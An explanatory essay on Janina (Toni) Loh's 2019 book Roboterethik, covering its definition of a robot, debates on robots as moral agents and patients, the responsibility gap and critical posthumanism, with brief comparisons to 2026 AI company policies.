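# Janina Loh's Roboterethik: Eine Einführung (2019)

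## What kind of book is it, and how is it built?

Janina Loh's *Roboterethik: Eine Einführung* (2019) is a German-language introduction to robot ethics, the part of philosophy that deals with the moral questions people face when they build robots and live with them. The Berlin publisher Suhrkamp published it on 16 December 2019 as number 2277 in its paperback series suhrkamp taschenbuch wissenschaft. In 241 small pages, the book discusses whether robots can act morally, whether they have moral value or even rights, and who is responsible when a robot harms a human being.

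The author, the philosopher Janina Loh, now goes by Toni Loh and uses they/them pronouns. According to the Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg staff profile *Prof. Dr Toni Loh*, Loh wrote a doctoral thesis on responsibility at the Humboldt University in Berlin, was a postdoctoral researcher at Kiel from 2013 to 2016, and then worked in the philosophy of technology and media at Vienna until 2021. Loh published an introduction to trans- and posthumanism in 2018, a year before *Roboterethik*. The later book draws on both subjects. Its third chapter is about responsibility, and much of its alternative to the usual theories comes from posthumanism. In September 2021 Loh became the ethicist of the Stiftung Liebenau, a foundation in Meckenbeuren on Lake Constance. Some biographies still end with that post, but Loh has been professor of applied ethics at the Bonn-Rhein-Sieg university since October 2024,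 according to phil.cologne's *About Toni Loh*.

Booksellers still list only the first edition. Suhrkamp offers the foreign rights under the title *Robot Ethics*, but its rights page lists no translation. Readers without German can turn to a separate introduction, also called *Robot Ethics* (2022), by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. Loh belonged to his team at Vienna while writing *Roboterethik*. They can also read *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (2023), an English anthology that Janina Loh edited with the philosopher Wulf Loh. Its introduction restates the definition of a robot and the division of the field from *Roboterethik*.

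### Why robots raise moral questions

Loh begins by arguing that technology is not neutral, contrary to a common intuition. People make technology, and making is a kind of action. Citing the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe, Michael Bratman and Donald Davidson, Loh distinguishes action from instinct or mere behaviour by the intention behind it. Someone who acts with an intention has weighed competing reasons, knowingly or not, and chosen one option over others on that basis. Values enter the action in this way, and through the action they enter its product. Robots therefore always raise moral questions, both through the values their makers build in and through their effects on society.

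The step from action to product needs the most scrutiny. A defender of neutrality can accept that the engineer had values but deny that they remain in the finished product, just as a carpenter's motives don't make a hammer good or bad. Loh's best example for answering this objection is in the first chapter. The sex robot Roxxxy, on the market since 2010, has five preset personalities, one of them called "Frigid Farah". Its software contains somebody's picture of women, whatever the buyer intends. The argument therefore looks sound for machines with programmed behaviour. But Loh applies it to technology in general, and understands technology broadly enough to include procedures and sign systems as well as devices. This broader claim probably needs more support than the opening paragraph gives it. Loh returns to the neutrality thesis in the last chapter.

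Another objection came from German academic philosophy, where robot ethics was not yet a generally accepted discipline in 2019. Some philosophers argued that ethics deals with human action, so an ethics of robots has no subject matter. Loh answers that robots would deserve a place in the moral universe even if they were incapable of moral action. Animals, plants, houses, cars, smartphones, landscapes and whole ecosystems are objects of moral action, and people ascribe value to many of them, in some cases even rights. What sort of value a robot has remains open, and Loh argues that this question belongs in ethics.

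This shows that there is something to discuss, but whether it gives robot ethics a subject of its own is less clear. The critic can reply that an ethics of smartphones is really about people and their property. The answer then depends largely on whether robots differ from smartphones in some morally relevant way.

### The basic terms

A moral agent is a being that can act morally or immorally, while a moral patient is one that others can treat morally well or badly. Loh adopts definitions from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), which in Loh's German wording describe agents as "entities that can perform actions" and patients as entities "that one can treat well or badly". A newborn child is a patient but not yet an agent. In *Roboterethik*, an earlier article in the magazine *Information Philosophie*, Loh describes agents as the smaller group because every moral agent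 also has moral value, but many things have moral value without being agents.

A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable for something else. For Loh, a robot that was a moral agent would potentially have intrinsic value, while one that was only a moral patient might have either kind. Calling a robot a moral patient therefore doesn't tell us which kind of value it has. For example, we ought not to kick a dog or scratch a museum piece, but only the dog has an interest in how it is treated.

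Loh also sorts the theories into exclusive and inclusive approaches. Jascha Bareis of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology explains the division, with page references, in a 2020 review, Bareis's *Roboterethik*. Exclusive approaches put the human being at the center of ethics (p. 37). In these approaches, only humans assign moral value to everything else, and a firm line separates subject from object. Inclusive approaches question that line and treat agency as arising between human and nonhuman beings (p. 95). An exclusive theory may still grant robots rights. Lenhart's *Rezension* (2020), a review in the Viennese journal *Medienimpulse*, counts Kate Darling's case for robot rights among the exclusive positions. Darling's argument still centers on human beings, because it defends such rights as a way to help people stay humane.

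Loh seems to have added the inclusive approaches to the scheme later. The magazine article divides robot ethics into only two fields, one for robots as patients and one for robots as agents, while the book includes the inclusive approaches as a third.

### Where robot ethics belongs

German-speaking philosophers divide applied ethics into *Bereichsethiken*, branches that each cover one domain. Loh distinguishes branches that deal with how humans treat something nonhuman, such as animal, plant and environmental ethics, from branches for special spheres of human life, such as medical ethics or the ethics of war. Robot ethics belongs to the first group, alongside animal ethics. It is part of machine ethics, because all robots are machines but not all machines are robots. Loh cites the American philosopher David Gunkel, who called the question of the machine the counterpart of the question of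 the animal. Descartes had given animals and machines the same status, and on Loh's account animals gained a higher status than machines only in the twentieth century.

Oliver Bendel, another writer on machine ethics, does not regard it as a *Bereichsethik* and places it on a level with the ethics of human beings. Robot ethics is then a germ cell and special area of machine ethics, unless one treats it as a *Bereichsethik*, which Bendel says people increasingly do. The dispute is partly about labels, but it also depends on what machine ethics studies. It makes sense to put machine ethics beside the study of human morality if its subject is the morality of machines, but it is a branch of human ethics if its subject is how people should deal with machines. Loh's classification assumes the second, since it rests on a view of ethics, going back to Aristotle, in which only human beings act. The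 book then spends many pages on whether that view is right. Loh acknowledges this tension, and says in the introduction that chapter 2 will examine theories that reject the boundary.

Robot ethics is also narrower than the philosophy of robots, which adds questions of knowledge, aesthetics, politics and law. Loh observes that philosophical anthropology, the study of what a human being is, has no counterpart for robots. Even philosophers usually settle for defining a robot in a few lines.

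### What counts as a robot

Loh's own definition is of that length too. It extends one by the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn. A robot is an electro-mechanical machine that

- (a) has a body of its own,
- (b) has at least one processor,
- (c) has sensors that gather information about the world,
- (d) has effectors, parts that turn signals into mechanical movement,
- (e) behaves in a way that is, or at least appears, autonomous, and
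- (f) can physically affect its surroundings.

Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. The shape of the body makes no difference.

Three familiar kinds of machine fail the test. A chatbot has no body of its own and no effectors, and it cannot physically affect anything. Loh excludes ordinary computers under condition (f) and compares the computer to the robot's "brain". A remote-controlled drone has a body, sensors and moving parts, but it fails condition (e) because a pilot steers it. The da Vinci surgical system also fails condition (e). Surgeons use its four arms for minimally invasive urological and gynaecological operations, but they guide the arms from a console throughout, and Loh says the system lacks autonomy even in a weak sense. Paro, an artificial baby seal for people with dementia, does count as a robot. It responds to stimuli, moves its head, tail and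 eyes, learns names and makes seal noises.

So the machine that operates on patients is not a robot, but the cuddly seal is. This is a little odd, but it follows from Loh's interest in whether a machine does anything of its own accord. The weak spot is the word "appears" in condition (e), because a drone also appears autonomous to someone on the ground who cannot see the pilot. To exclude the drone, one has to read "appears" as "appears to someone who knows how the machine is run". Loh admits that embodiment, autonomy and influence are all ambiguous and need explaining, and does not mean to apply the distinction strictly. The narrow sense is meant to stop "robot" from becoming another word for "machine".

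Most readers now meet AI through language models, which the book, strictly speaking, is not about. Arguments that depend on touch, bodily closeness or physical injury apply poorly to a program on a screen, but questions about which capacities make something an agent, or who answers for what a learning system does, don't obviously depend on having a body. Loh also goes beyond the definition in practice. Chapter 1 touches on programs that advise on medication, and the 2023 anthology, whose introduction repeats the six conditions, includes a chapter by Eva Weber-Guskar on relationships with the chatbot Replika. A language model that controls a robot body would fit the definition, as the "brain" of the whole.

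### The four chapters

After a ten-page introduction, chapter 1 (pages 19 to 34) surveys five fields of robotics: work, autonomous driving, medicine and care, sex, and the military. Loh leaves out others, such as household robots, toys and robots in education.

In discussing work, Loh starts with factory robots and the jobs that the industry calls dull, dangerous and dirty, then turns to Hannah Arendt. Arendt distinguished labour, which keeps us alive, from making lasting things and from acting with others, and thought that modern society had been reduced to labour alone. If machines take over that labour, people may no longer know what else to do. Loh concludes only that these problems of modern society exist independently of robots and that robots make them acute.

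The pages on driving are more concrete. Three children run in front of a self-driving car that cannot stop in time. Parked cars block the right, and if the car swerves left it will hit an elderly cyclist. A utilitarian would steer into the cyclist to minimise the loss of life. The Kantian principle, which Loh also finds in the German constitution, is that human dignity forbids adding up lives, but Loh concedes that as the numbers grow, many people come to feel that they matter. Loh follows the 2017 report of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving in rejecting any weighing of victims by their characteristics. The car should look for a safe way round, and if there is none it should brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane, whoever is there. That rule is itself a moral decision made before the journey starts, and it illustrates the argument against neutrality better than anything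 in the introduction.

In medicine and care, the hard cases arise in everyday life. A care robot at home may protect an old woman's freedom by keeping her out of a nursing home. But if she refuses her tablets, should the robot make her take them, or call her doctor or her family? On sex robots, Loh discusses the objection of Kathleen Richardson, who founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015 and regards the machines as part of a wider culture of exploitation. Loh extends the objection to Samantha, a model whose makers gave it the ability to say no. If the user can simply override the refusal, it might teach the wrong lesson. Finally, Loh includes military robots because they attract enormous sums and may have to make life-and-death decisions.

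Chapters 2 and 3 make up most of the book, with 91 and 78 pages, and they share one plan.

| Part of the chapter | Chapter 2: moral status | Chapter 3: responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 13 pages | 12 pages |
| Robots as subjects | 24 pages | 24 pages |
| Robots as objects | 23 pages | 25 pages |
| Inclusive approaches | 26 pages | 11 pages |
| Critical interim review | 5 pages | 6 pages |

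Chapter 2 discusses robots as subjects that act and as objects that others treat well or badly. Chapter 3 discusses them as subjects that might bear responsibility and as objects for which human beings have to answer. Loh says that chapter 2 roughly follows Gunkel's *The Machine Question* (2012). Chapter 3 applies the same pattern to responsibility, the topic of Loh's doctorate. The inclusive approaches get the longest part of chapter 2 but less than half as much space in chapter 3, so readers learn far less about what these approaches would change about blame and liability.

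According to Lenhart, Loh connects the positions by applying each one to the same five robots, which differ in complexity and purpose. Besides Paro, they include BlessU2, an art project that dispenses blessings, and iCub, which resembles a child of two to four. Tables at the end of the chapters compare the positions. Lenhart welcomed these, having sometimes lost track among so many similar theories.

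Chapter 4 is a nine-page plea for an "inclusive and critical discourse" about technology, above all in schools, technical training and companies.

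## Can a robot act morally, and can it be wronged?

In the first half of chapter 2, Loh considers only the exclusive approaches, which measure robots against human capacities. Loh addresses the practical question of how morality could be built into a machine before turning to the philosophical ones, and distinguishes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods. *Robotik in allen Lebenslagen?* (Decker 2022) summarises the book's treatment of these methods, and Loh's earlier magazine article covers them in more detail.

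### Three ways to give a machine morality

In the top-down approach, engineers write the moral rules in advance, such as the Ten Commandments, the Golden Rule, Kant's categorical imperative or the laws that Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. Decker sees the advantage of such rules in their "if this, then that" form, which is easy to program. But the programmer has to decide beforehand how the robot will interpret a word like "harm". Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing, and it outranks the law that robots must obey. When the old woman from chapter 1 refuses her tablets, the robot must override her if a missed dose counts as harm, but must not if forcing her does. The law doesn't specify which reading is right.

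Loh adds a dilemma about how detailed the rules should be. A single abstract principle like the categorical imperative can't conflict with other rules, but a machine may be unable to derive anything definite from it. Concrete rules are easier to apply, but their concreteness also makes them conflict more often. Loh says a purely top-down machine lacks common sense.

In the bottom-up approach, engineers supply only basic abilities and let the system learn moral behaviour by trial and error, imitation or reward. Some researchers copy evolution by having many slightly different programs judge the same ethical case, then recombining those that solve it satisfactorily and setting them new cases. Others copy human upbringing, in which empathy matters. Loh separates perceptual empathy, where seeing an emotion triggers a matching reaction, from imaginative empathy, where one puts oneself in another's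 place. Small children and chimpanzees have perceptual empathy, and engineers had already produced rudimentary versions in machines when Loh wrote. Only human beings had so far developed imaginative empathy.

A learned morality can fit the situation in a way that a fixed rule can't. But the system reaches states that nobody programmed and nobody can reproduce, which is worrying in a machine that lifts patients out of bed. The evolutionary version still relies partly on rules, because somebody has to decide, outside the learning process, what counts as solving a case "satisfactorily".

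Hybrid methods give a robot a fixed frame of basic values and let it learn within that frame. Loh's example is a care robot for old people that the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn has been designing. According to Decker, it does not exist yet. Under Misselhorn's plan, researchers would find out which values matter to the people in care, present them with scenarios in which those values conflict, and train the robot on their decisions. Loh thinks this approach suits machines with many purposes. A robot that helps in the garden, gives foot massages and advises on clothes needs far more room to adapt than one that only lays the table.

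The difficulty is deciding where the frame should end. If a patient values privacy above safety, should the robot learn to leave her alone after a fall? The designers have to decide in advance which values a user may change, so they face the top-down problem again on a smaller scale.

Loh does not make the comparison, but OpenAI now guides its models in a similar way. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says that OpenAI's models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that they must also respect firm safety boundaries. OpenAI trains its models to respect these boundaries, so in this case even the fixed frame is partly learned.

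### What it takes to be a moral agent

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen begin *Moral Machines* (2009) with driverless trains, which engineers program to stop at once if there are people on the track. Wallach and Allen regard this as a rudimentary moral decision, because a human driver in the same position would be making one. Loh concludes only that the resemblance makes the question worth asking, not that the train acts morally in the full sense.

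Wallach and Allen then place machines on a graph with two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to moral values. In a 2016 chapter, Loh goes through their examples. A hammer scores zero on both. A gun with a child lock has no autonomy but a little built-in moral sensitivity, while an autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but little sensitivity. The gun and the autopilot have "operational morality", meaning their designers and users remain fully in control. Only human beings have full morality, but a system has "functional morality" once it can itself assess moral challenges and respond to them. The example is MedEthEx, a program with built-in principles of medical ethics that gives advice on treating patients.

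The scale rests on functional equivalence, which means that a machine need not understand or feel anything as long as it behaves as though it did. Loh reads this as a version of the weak AI hypothesis, that machines could act as if they were intelligent, in contrast to the strong hypothesis that they would really be thinking. Loh also defends functional equivalence by arguing that we can't prove that other people have free will either. We assume it in beings sufficiently like us, so we already rely on outward behaviour in their case.

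The lowest level of the scale demands so little that a gun with a child lock meets it. The lock is evidence of the foresight of whoever fitted it, and Wallach and Allen themselves call machines at this level "direct extensions of their designers' values". It is hard to see what anyone gains by calling the gun a moral agent, even of the lowest grade. The functional level is more interesting, but Loh complains that Wallach and Allen say very little about where it begins.

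In the earlier articles, Loh makes her own proposal, which is to place machines on the scale according to their algorithms. Programs that always take the same steps to the same result sit at the bottom of the scale or below it. Programs that reach the same result by varying steps count as operational, such as a sorting program that picks its starting point at random but always ends with the same list. If the results can vary too, the program counts as functional, and Loh associates this with the ability to learn. Loh calls the scheme a first rough idea, and it has a serious flaw, because it seems to pick out unpredictability more than learning. A program that rolls dice gives varying results but learns nothing. Engineers can also run a trained neural network so that the same input always gives the same output, although learning has shaped everything it does.

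Loh gets further with the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguishes four kinds of autonomy:

- personal autonomy, the ability to set one's own values and final ends
- moral autonomy, the ability to reflect on one's own principles and ethical convictions
- rational autonomy, acting on the weightiest reasons
- agential autonomy, behaviour that outside factors do not fully determine

Loh accepts that present machines have functional equivalents of rational and agential autonomy, because algorithms can represent the weight of reasons and a system can change its internal state without an outside stimulus. Loh thinks only human beings will have personal and moral autonomy for the foreseeable future. Loh finds it hard to imagine a machine equivalent of Harry Frankfurt's second-order volitions, which are wishes about which of one's desires should move one to act.

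This gives Loh a clear line between people and machines, but the line may not be stable. If a machine needs only to behave as though it weighs reasons to have rational autonomy, then behaving as though it reflects on its principles ought to be enough for moral autonomy. The line then depends on a forecast about what machines will be able to imitate. That forecast looks less safe than it did in 2019, because chatbots in 2026 can criticise and rewrite a set of principles on request.

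Misselhorn says agency requires self-origination and acting for reasons, both of which come in degrees. Decker lists three marks of self-origination: the system changes its state in response to a stimulus, it can also do so without one, and it can change how it reacts. Some robots run software that contains goals for how their surroundings should be, a representation of how they are, and plans for reaching the goals. Misselhorn treats these as functional equivalents of desires, beliefs and intentions, so that the robot acts as if for reasons. She therefore grants some machines limited agency, and she uses Wallach and Allen's functional morality to account for the moral part of it. Full moral agency would also require consciousness and free will (p. 65).

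Loh answers, on behalf of this kind of view, the objection that a robot's reasons belong to the programmers who chose its goals. The reply is that where an agent's reasons came from is secondary. Parents and teachers gave us many of ours, and education could be called a very soft form of programming. This reply works only to the extent that the robot can later revise what its makers put in, as a grown child can. That is probably why the third mark, changing the way one reacts, matters most.

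John Sullins argued in 2006 that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person if it meets three conditions. It must be autonomous, in the sense that nobody else directly controls it. Its behaviour must make sense only if we ascribe to it an intention to do good or harm. And it must behave in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent. Bernhard Koch, of the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg, notes that Loh twice criticises Sullins for overlooking that responsibility is on a different level from intention and autonomy (pp. 54 and 144). Presumably Loh means that only a being that already has autonomy can bear responsibility. If so, Loh is right that the conditions overlap, but this matters little, because a robot that met the responsibility condition would also have met the autonomy condition.

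### Paro and iCub

The magazine article already classifies two of the five test robots. Kismet, a robot head from MIT that moves its ears, eyes and lips and responds to voices, counts as an operational agent. Cog counts as a very weak functional agent, or at least a strong operational one, because it can learn. After several attempts with a toy car, Cog pushed it only from the front or back, having found that it doesn't move when pushed from the side. Loh also credits Cog with more ethical sensitivity than Kismet, but the toy car example doesn't support this, because although Cog did learn, it learned only a fact about toy cars.

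BlessU-2 shows a similar gap between moral content and moral ability. Its makers supplied the words of its blessings, so it would hardly rise above the operational level on Wallach and Allen's scale. This judgment is an inference, as are the judgments in the following table, which applies the conditions above to the robot seal Paro and the childlike robot iCub. They are not copied from Loh's own table on page 73.

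| Account | Paro | iCub |
|---|---|---|
| Wallach and Allen | Operational, since its makers built in the aim of comforting patients | Weakly functional, if what it learns includes values |
| Darwall | Agential autonomy at most | Agential autonomy and some rational autonomy |
| Misselhorn | A little self-origination, no acting for reasons | A weak degree of both, if its software makes plans |
| Sullins | No direct operator, but no intention to do good or harm and no grasp of responsibility | The same, unless learning supplies what Paro lacks |

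Paro's responses make it more than a motorized stuffed toy, but nothing it does needs to be explained in terms of reasons. iCub does better on most of the accounts because the consortium of universities that built it as a research platform meant it to learn. Loh describes such robots as gradually acquiring skills from which they derive principles of action for particular situations. iCub's place in the table therefore depends on the program a laboratory is running on it, and with just a few simple reflexes installed it would rank level with Paro.

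Neither robot is a full moral agent on any of these accounts. Lenhart observes that most of the exclusive positions in the book deny robots agency altogether, for lack of autonomy, consciousness, communication or emotion. They more often accept robots as moral patients.

### Can anyone wrong a robot?

Many of these positions treat robots as tools. On this view, people decide what a robot may do and who is responsible for an accident. The moral questions are about use: whether robots belong in therapy, what a company's code of ethics should say, and whether relationships with robots are desirable. Paro has instrumental value, so anyone who smashes it damages the care home's property and perhaps upsets a patient, but does not wrong Paro.

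Kate Darling argues for robot rights on the grounds that they help people stay humane, which doesn't entirely give up this picture. Loh compares her argument with Kant's, that cruelty to animals is wrong because it coarsens the people who commit it. On this argument, people respond to some robots as if they were alive, so those who treat such a robot cruelly would get used to cruelty and carry the habit over to how they treat other people. Society therefore has a reason to forbid cruelty to these robots, much as it forbids tormenting animals.

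The claim that people who mistreat robots will go on to mistreat people is empirical and could be false. People who kick a robot dog may know that it is only a robot and still be kind to real dogs. If so, this argument for protecting robots fails, because it doesn't rest on any property of the robots themselves.

Even if the claim is true, the argument supports protecting robots only for the sake of people's character, not because robots are owed anything. On this argument, a technician who feels nothing while dismantling a Paro, with nobody watching, does nothing wrong. The protection also depends on appearance. A robot seal with big eyes would qualify, a far more capable factory arm would not, and a lifelike doll with no processor might. "Rights" is therefore a misleading word for what Darling defends, which are duties people owe to one another about how they treat robots.

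The standard objection to Kant's argument in animal ethics is that kicking a dog is wrong mainly because it hurts the dog, not because of what it does to the kicker's character. This objection depends on the dog being able to suffer. If robots can't suffer, nothing is missing from Darling's account, and the argument suits robots better than it suits animals.

Anyone who says that a robot itself can be wronged needs a reason to think it has intrinsic value. Philosophers have based intrinsic value on being human, the capacity to suffer, being alive or being part of nature. In the magazine article, Loh suggests adding the ability to learn, and calls this position "mathenocentrism", from a Greek word for learning. Cog and iCub might then have intrinsic value, while simpler machines would have high instrumental value. Loh gives little reason for choosing this ability. A spam filter learns, but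 nothing seems to go well or badly for it. The capacity to suffer at least explains why a being would have a stake in how others treat it.

Any theory of this kind also has to say what the robot is. Koch imagines a care home with ten identical Paros, which the staff hand out as needed and set up with the program for each patient. He asks what someone who destroys one of them has destroyed, since the software fitted to patient A survives in the other seals or in the cloud. Decker mentions the film *Ich bin dein Mensch*, in which a humanoid robot has adapted extensively to one person and its memory is about to be deleted, though its body would survive. Decker wonders which viewers felt regret. Those who did probably cared about the memory, and by that standard the destroyed Paro is no great loss. Loh's definition suggests the opposite, because it requires a robot to have a body of its own.

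The puzzle matters only to those who want to give the robot value for its own sake, because they must say whether that value belongs to the body, the program or both. It doesn't matter to anyone who regards Paro as equipment, or to Darling, for whom smashing the seal in front of a patient is brutal whatever happens to the software. The inclusive approaches in the second half of the chapter locate moral status in relations instead, and might start from the patient's bond with the seal.

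In 2026 a similar dispute broke out over language models, which have no bodies. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced that the company would address abusive behaviour toward its Claude models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the rule bans only "sustained and needless" cruelty and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Goa adds that Anthropic enforces it with a tool that lets Claude end a conversation, which the company introduced in 2025 as exploratory work on "potential model welfare". Goa also reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, has publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious, a position close to the view of robots as tools. Anthropic's position is harder to place, because its talk of welfare leaves open that the model has a claim of its own, whereas Darling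 could support a ban on pointless cruelty for the sake of the users. Suleyman could accept the same ban for Darling's reason without conceding anything about consciousness.

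## Who is responsible for what robots do, and what does posthumanism change?

According to the accounts in chapter 2, no robot built so far is a full moral agent, so it seems that people must answer for the harm robots do. Chapter 3 of *Roboterethik* examines whether this is true and, if so, which people are responsible. It builds on a theory of responsibility that Loh had already developed in a doctoral thesis and several articles.

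### What it takes to answer for something

The German word for responsibility, *Verantwortung*, contains the word for "answer". Loh (2017), in *Verantwortung und Roboterethik*, builds on this and understands responsibility as the ability to answer for something. Rain makes a street wet, but it can't explain itself, so we call it responsible only metaphorically. When we call a person responsible for a death, we expect an explanation as well as a cause, and perhaps an admission of guilt.

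Loh names three conditions that anyone must meet to bear responsibility:

- the ability to communicate, because answering is a kind of communication
- autonomous agency, which includes knowing the consequences of one's actions, understanding their context, being one person over time and having some influence on events
- judgment, which includes reflection and reason, but also promising, trust and reliability

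The book has the same three conditions (pp. 133–134). They all come in degrees, and so does responsibility.

Any particular responsibility also has five elements. A subject is responsible for an object, to an authority, towards an addressee, and under certain norms. In Loh's example, a thief is responsible for a stolen book to a judge, towards the book's owner, under criminal law. Loh thinks other theorists underrate the addressee, who is the reason the responsibility exists. An addressee doesn't have to meet the three conditions. Parents can be responsible towards their baby, for example, even though the baby can't be responsible for anything.

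When machines can learn, it is hard to identify the subject of responsibility, the one who is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could foresee and control what it would do. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that its makers could not predict and its users cannot control. If it injures someone, the makers and users have a good excuse, and the machine itself cannot answer for the harm. In the article *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019), Loh cites Matthias only in passing, as one source of a widespread worry.

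### A crash with nobody at the wheel

Suppose that while its owner sits inside reading, a self-driving car hits a cyclist because its software misclassified her as a shadow. Loh's five elements apply to this case as follows.

| Element | In the crash |
|---|---|
| Subject | Disputed: the owner, the carmaker, the software company or the car |
| Object | The collision, or the earlier decision to sell the software |
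| Authority | A court, and perhaps the public |
| Addressee | The cyclist |
| Norms | Traffic law, product liability law and ordinary morality |

Only the first row is really difficult. In the second part of *Verantwortung und Roboterethik*, Loh (2018) rules out holding the car responsible. Loh places driving systems at the operational level of Wallach and Allen's scale and compares their capacity for responsibility to that of an infant, an animal or a very young child. One of Loh's reasons is that such systems can't learn. This was already doubtful in 2018, when developers were using trained neural networks to recognise pedestrians, although the cars didn't usually keep learning on their own on the road. Loh's better reason is that there are always people around who are better qualified to take responsibility.

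To work out who is responsible, Loh borrows the idea of a responsibility network from the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser, who had not defined it precisely. Everyone involved in an event bears responsibility to the extent that they meet the three conditions. In road traffic, this includes drivers (even when they aren't driving), owners, dealers, programmers, designers, lawyers, driving instructors, pedestrians and the general public. Nobody can answer for road traffic as a whole, so Loh divides it into smaller objects of responsibility, such as keeping people safe, getting them quickly from A to B, and preparing learners for the moral problems of driving. The same person can have several roles. A car's owner is responsible for installing its updates, but is also an addressee of the carmaker's responsibility to build a safe vehicle. The car itself can be an object or even an addressee of responsibility,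 but not a subject.

In a footnote, Loh suggests that German civil law already works a little like this. The injured cyclist can claim damages from the car's keeper. The keeper may then recover the money from the carmaker, and the carmaker from the software company. The law can also divide damages according to each party's share of the fault.

The network is a useful list of people to question, but I doubt that it closes the responsibility gap by itself. A driving instructor and a programmer may be equally able to communicate, act and judge, yet only the programmer worked on the software that missed the cyclist. We can use the three conditions to decide who can bear responsibility at all, but to find out how much each person bears, we also need to know what they contributed and what they could have prevented. The chain of payments doesn't close the gap either, because it can work when nobody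 is to blame. If the programmers tested their software carefully and nobody could have predicted the mistake, the cyclist may get her money, but Matthias's question about who is responsible is still unanswered.

Loh's distinction between responsibility for the past and for the future gives a better answer. The software company could not foresee this collision, but it could foresee that its software would sometimes fail in unexpected ways. It still chose to put the car on the road, and it can be held responsible for that choice. Loh's example of a self-driving ambulance supports this. The ambulance is carrying a badly injured teenager when another teenager steps into the road. Braking hard will kill the patient, and driving on will kill the pedestrian. Nobody decides in that second, so whoever wrote or approved the program decided beforehand, or neglected to. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous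 Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a volume edited by Nathalie Smuha, also argues that autonomous AI causes no responsibility gap.

Loh allows that this could change. If very complex machines one day reach the functional level, their makers might relate to them as parents do to almost grown-up children. The makers could then bear less responsibility for what the machines do, though they would always bear some.

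### Would an ordinary algorithm qualify?

Bareis objects that Loh's three conditions are so weak that an algorithm easily meets them. It counts as communicating because it takes an input and produces an output. It has some room for manoeuvre, unlike a traffic light, because it searches through possible solutions. If it learns, it also counts as judging its own outputs, because it keeps scoring them.

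The driving software might score carrying on at 0.9 and braking at 0.4, and therefore carry on. These scores rank the options by a measure that engineers chose. The software cannot assess whether the measure is a good one, or whether a possible cyclist should count for more than a smooth ride. Loh's 2017 account of judgment requires something like this, because a responsible agent has to assess its conduct against norms and commit itself to reasons. Loh also calls answering a heightened form of merely replying, so producing an output is not enough. After the crash, engineers can print out the scores and explain them to the cyclist, but then the engineers are answering her. An ordinary algorithm therefore fails the conditions as Loh defines them.

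Bareis has a stronger case against the way Loh applies them. In the 2018 article, Loh finds a rudimentary ability to communicate in the few sounds that the robot head Kismet can make, and a minimal form of judgment in its reactions to very simple questions. By that standard, scoring a path also involves a little judgment. The problem is functional equivalence, which requires only the right behaviour. Loh defended this idea again in a November 2020 podcast, transcribed in Wendland, Lahn and Vetter's *Dass Roboter uns Emotionen vorgaukeln, kann sehr wichtig sein* (2021), saying that machines can already simulate many things, including empathy, autonomy and responsibility.

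A car connected to a language model could now explain its braking and apologise fluently. Loh's mention of promises and reliability suggests that this would not be enough to make the car responsible, because people who answer for a crash also commit themselves to acting differently, and others can hold them to it. The car's apology makes no such commitment if the language model has no influence on how the car brakes in future. If the model did have that influence, and the car then braked as promised, Loh would find it harder to deny that the car can be responsible.

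### Three things called posthumanism

Supporters of the inclusive approaches in chapters 2.3 and 3.3 think it is a mistake to look for the responsible party by checking each candidate for a list of properties. Much of this criticism comes from critical posthumanism, which is easy to confuse with two very different movements. Loh's 2018 introduction to trans- and posthumanism distinguishes the three, as Schwerzmann (2020) explains in a review.

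Transhumanists such as Max More and Nick Bostrom see technology as a means of improving human beings, for example by extending their lives or altering their genes. Technological posthumanists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, for whom technology is the goal, expect an artificial superintelligence to supersede humanity and hope to upload human minds to computers. Critical posthumanists, among them Rosi Braidotti, Donna Haraway and Karen Barad, criticise the humanist picture of "the" human being and the oppositions that support it, such as mind and body, nature and culture, or human and machine. They don't seek to enhance or replace humans. Loh belongs to this third group, and answered "absolutely not" when the podcast host asked whether Loh wanted to overcome humanity.

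Loh's main target is essentialism, the view that fixed essential properties define a kind of being. One argument against it, which extends the earlier point about free will, is that a moral order that depends on such properties rests on guesswork if we can't prove that other people have them. The other is that people have often justified racism and sexism by denying that others had some supposedly human ability.

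The historical argument shows that false claims about what people lack are dangerous, but not that every claim about human nature is. Opponents of slavery also made an essentialist argument when they appealed to what all human beings have in common.

### From properties to relations

The inclusive thinkers offer several alternatives. According to Lenhart, Loh presents Haraway's *Staying with the Trouble* as an ethics of kinship that can include robots. Kinship here is a bond that beings form by living together and responding to one another, whatever their species or origin. Barad goes further, drawing on quantum mechanics to argue that separate things only take shape within an encounter, of which the human being is just one component. Barad calls this "intra-action", because "interaction" suggests that the things already existed separately. What Loh calls an ethics of reconfiguration comes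 from Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with machines. On this view, humans and machines continually shape each other, so people draw the line between them and can redraw it.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh apply similar ideas to moral status. Gunkel reverses the usual order, in which we first find out what a robot is and then work out how to treat it. In Loh and Loh's summary of his essay *The Relational Turn*, the question has less to do with robots than with who belongs to "we". Coeckelbergh also holds that moral standing arises from how an entity appears to us and the relations we have with it. On this view, Paro's status would come from its relationship with the patient who strokes and talks to it, regardless of what its processor can do.

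Loh extends this to responsibility, arguing that it takes place "exclusively in the interaction between beings" and doesn't belong to any single one of them (p. 187). This radically expands the circle of possible bearers of responsibility to include nonhuman beings, which Loh calls "subject-objects" because subject and object are no longer clearly distinct roles (p. 197).

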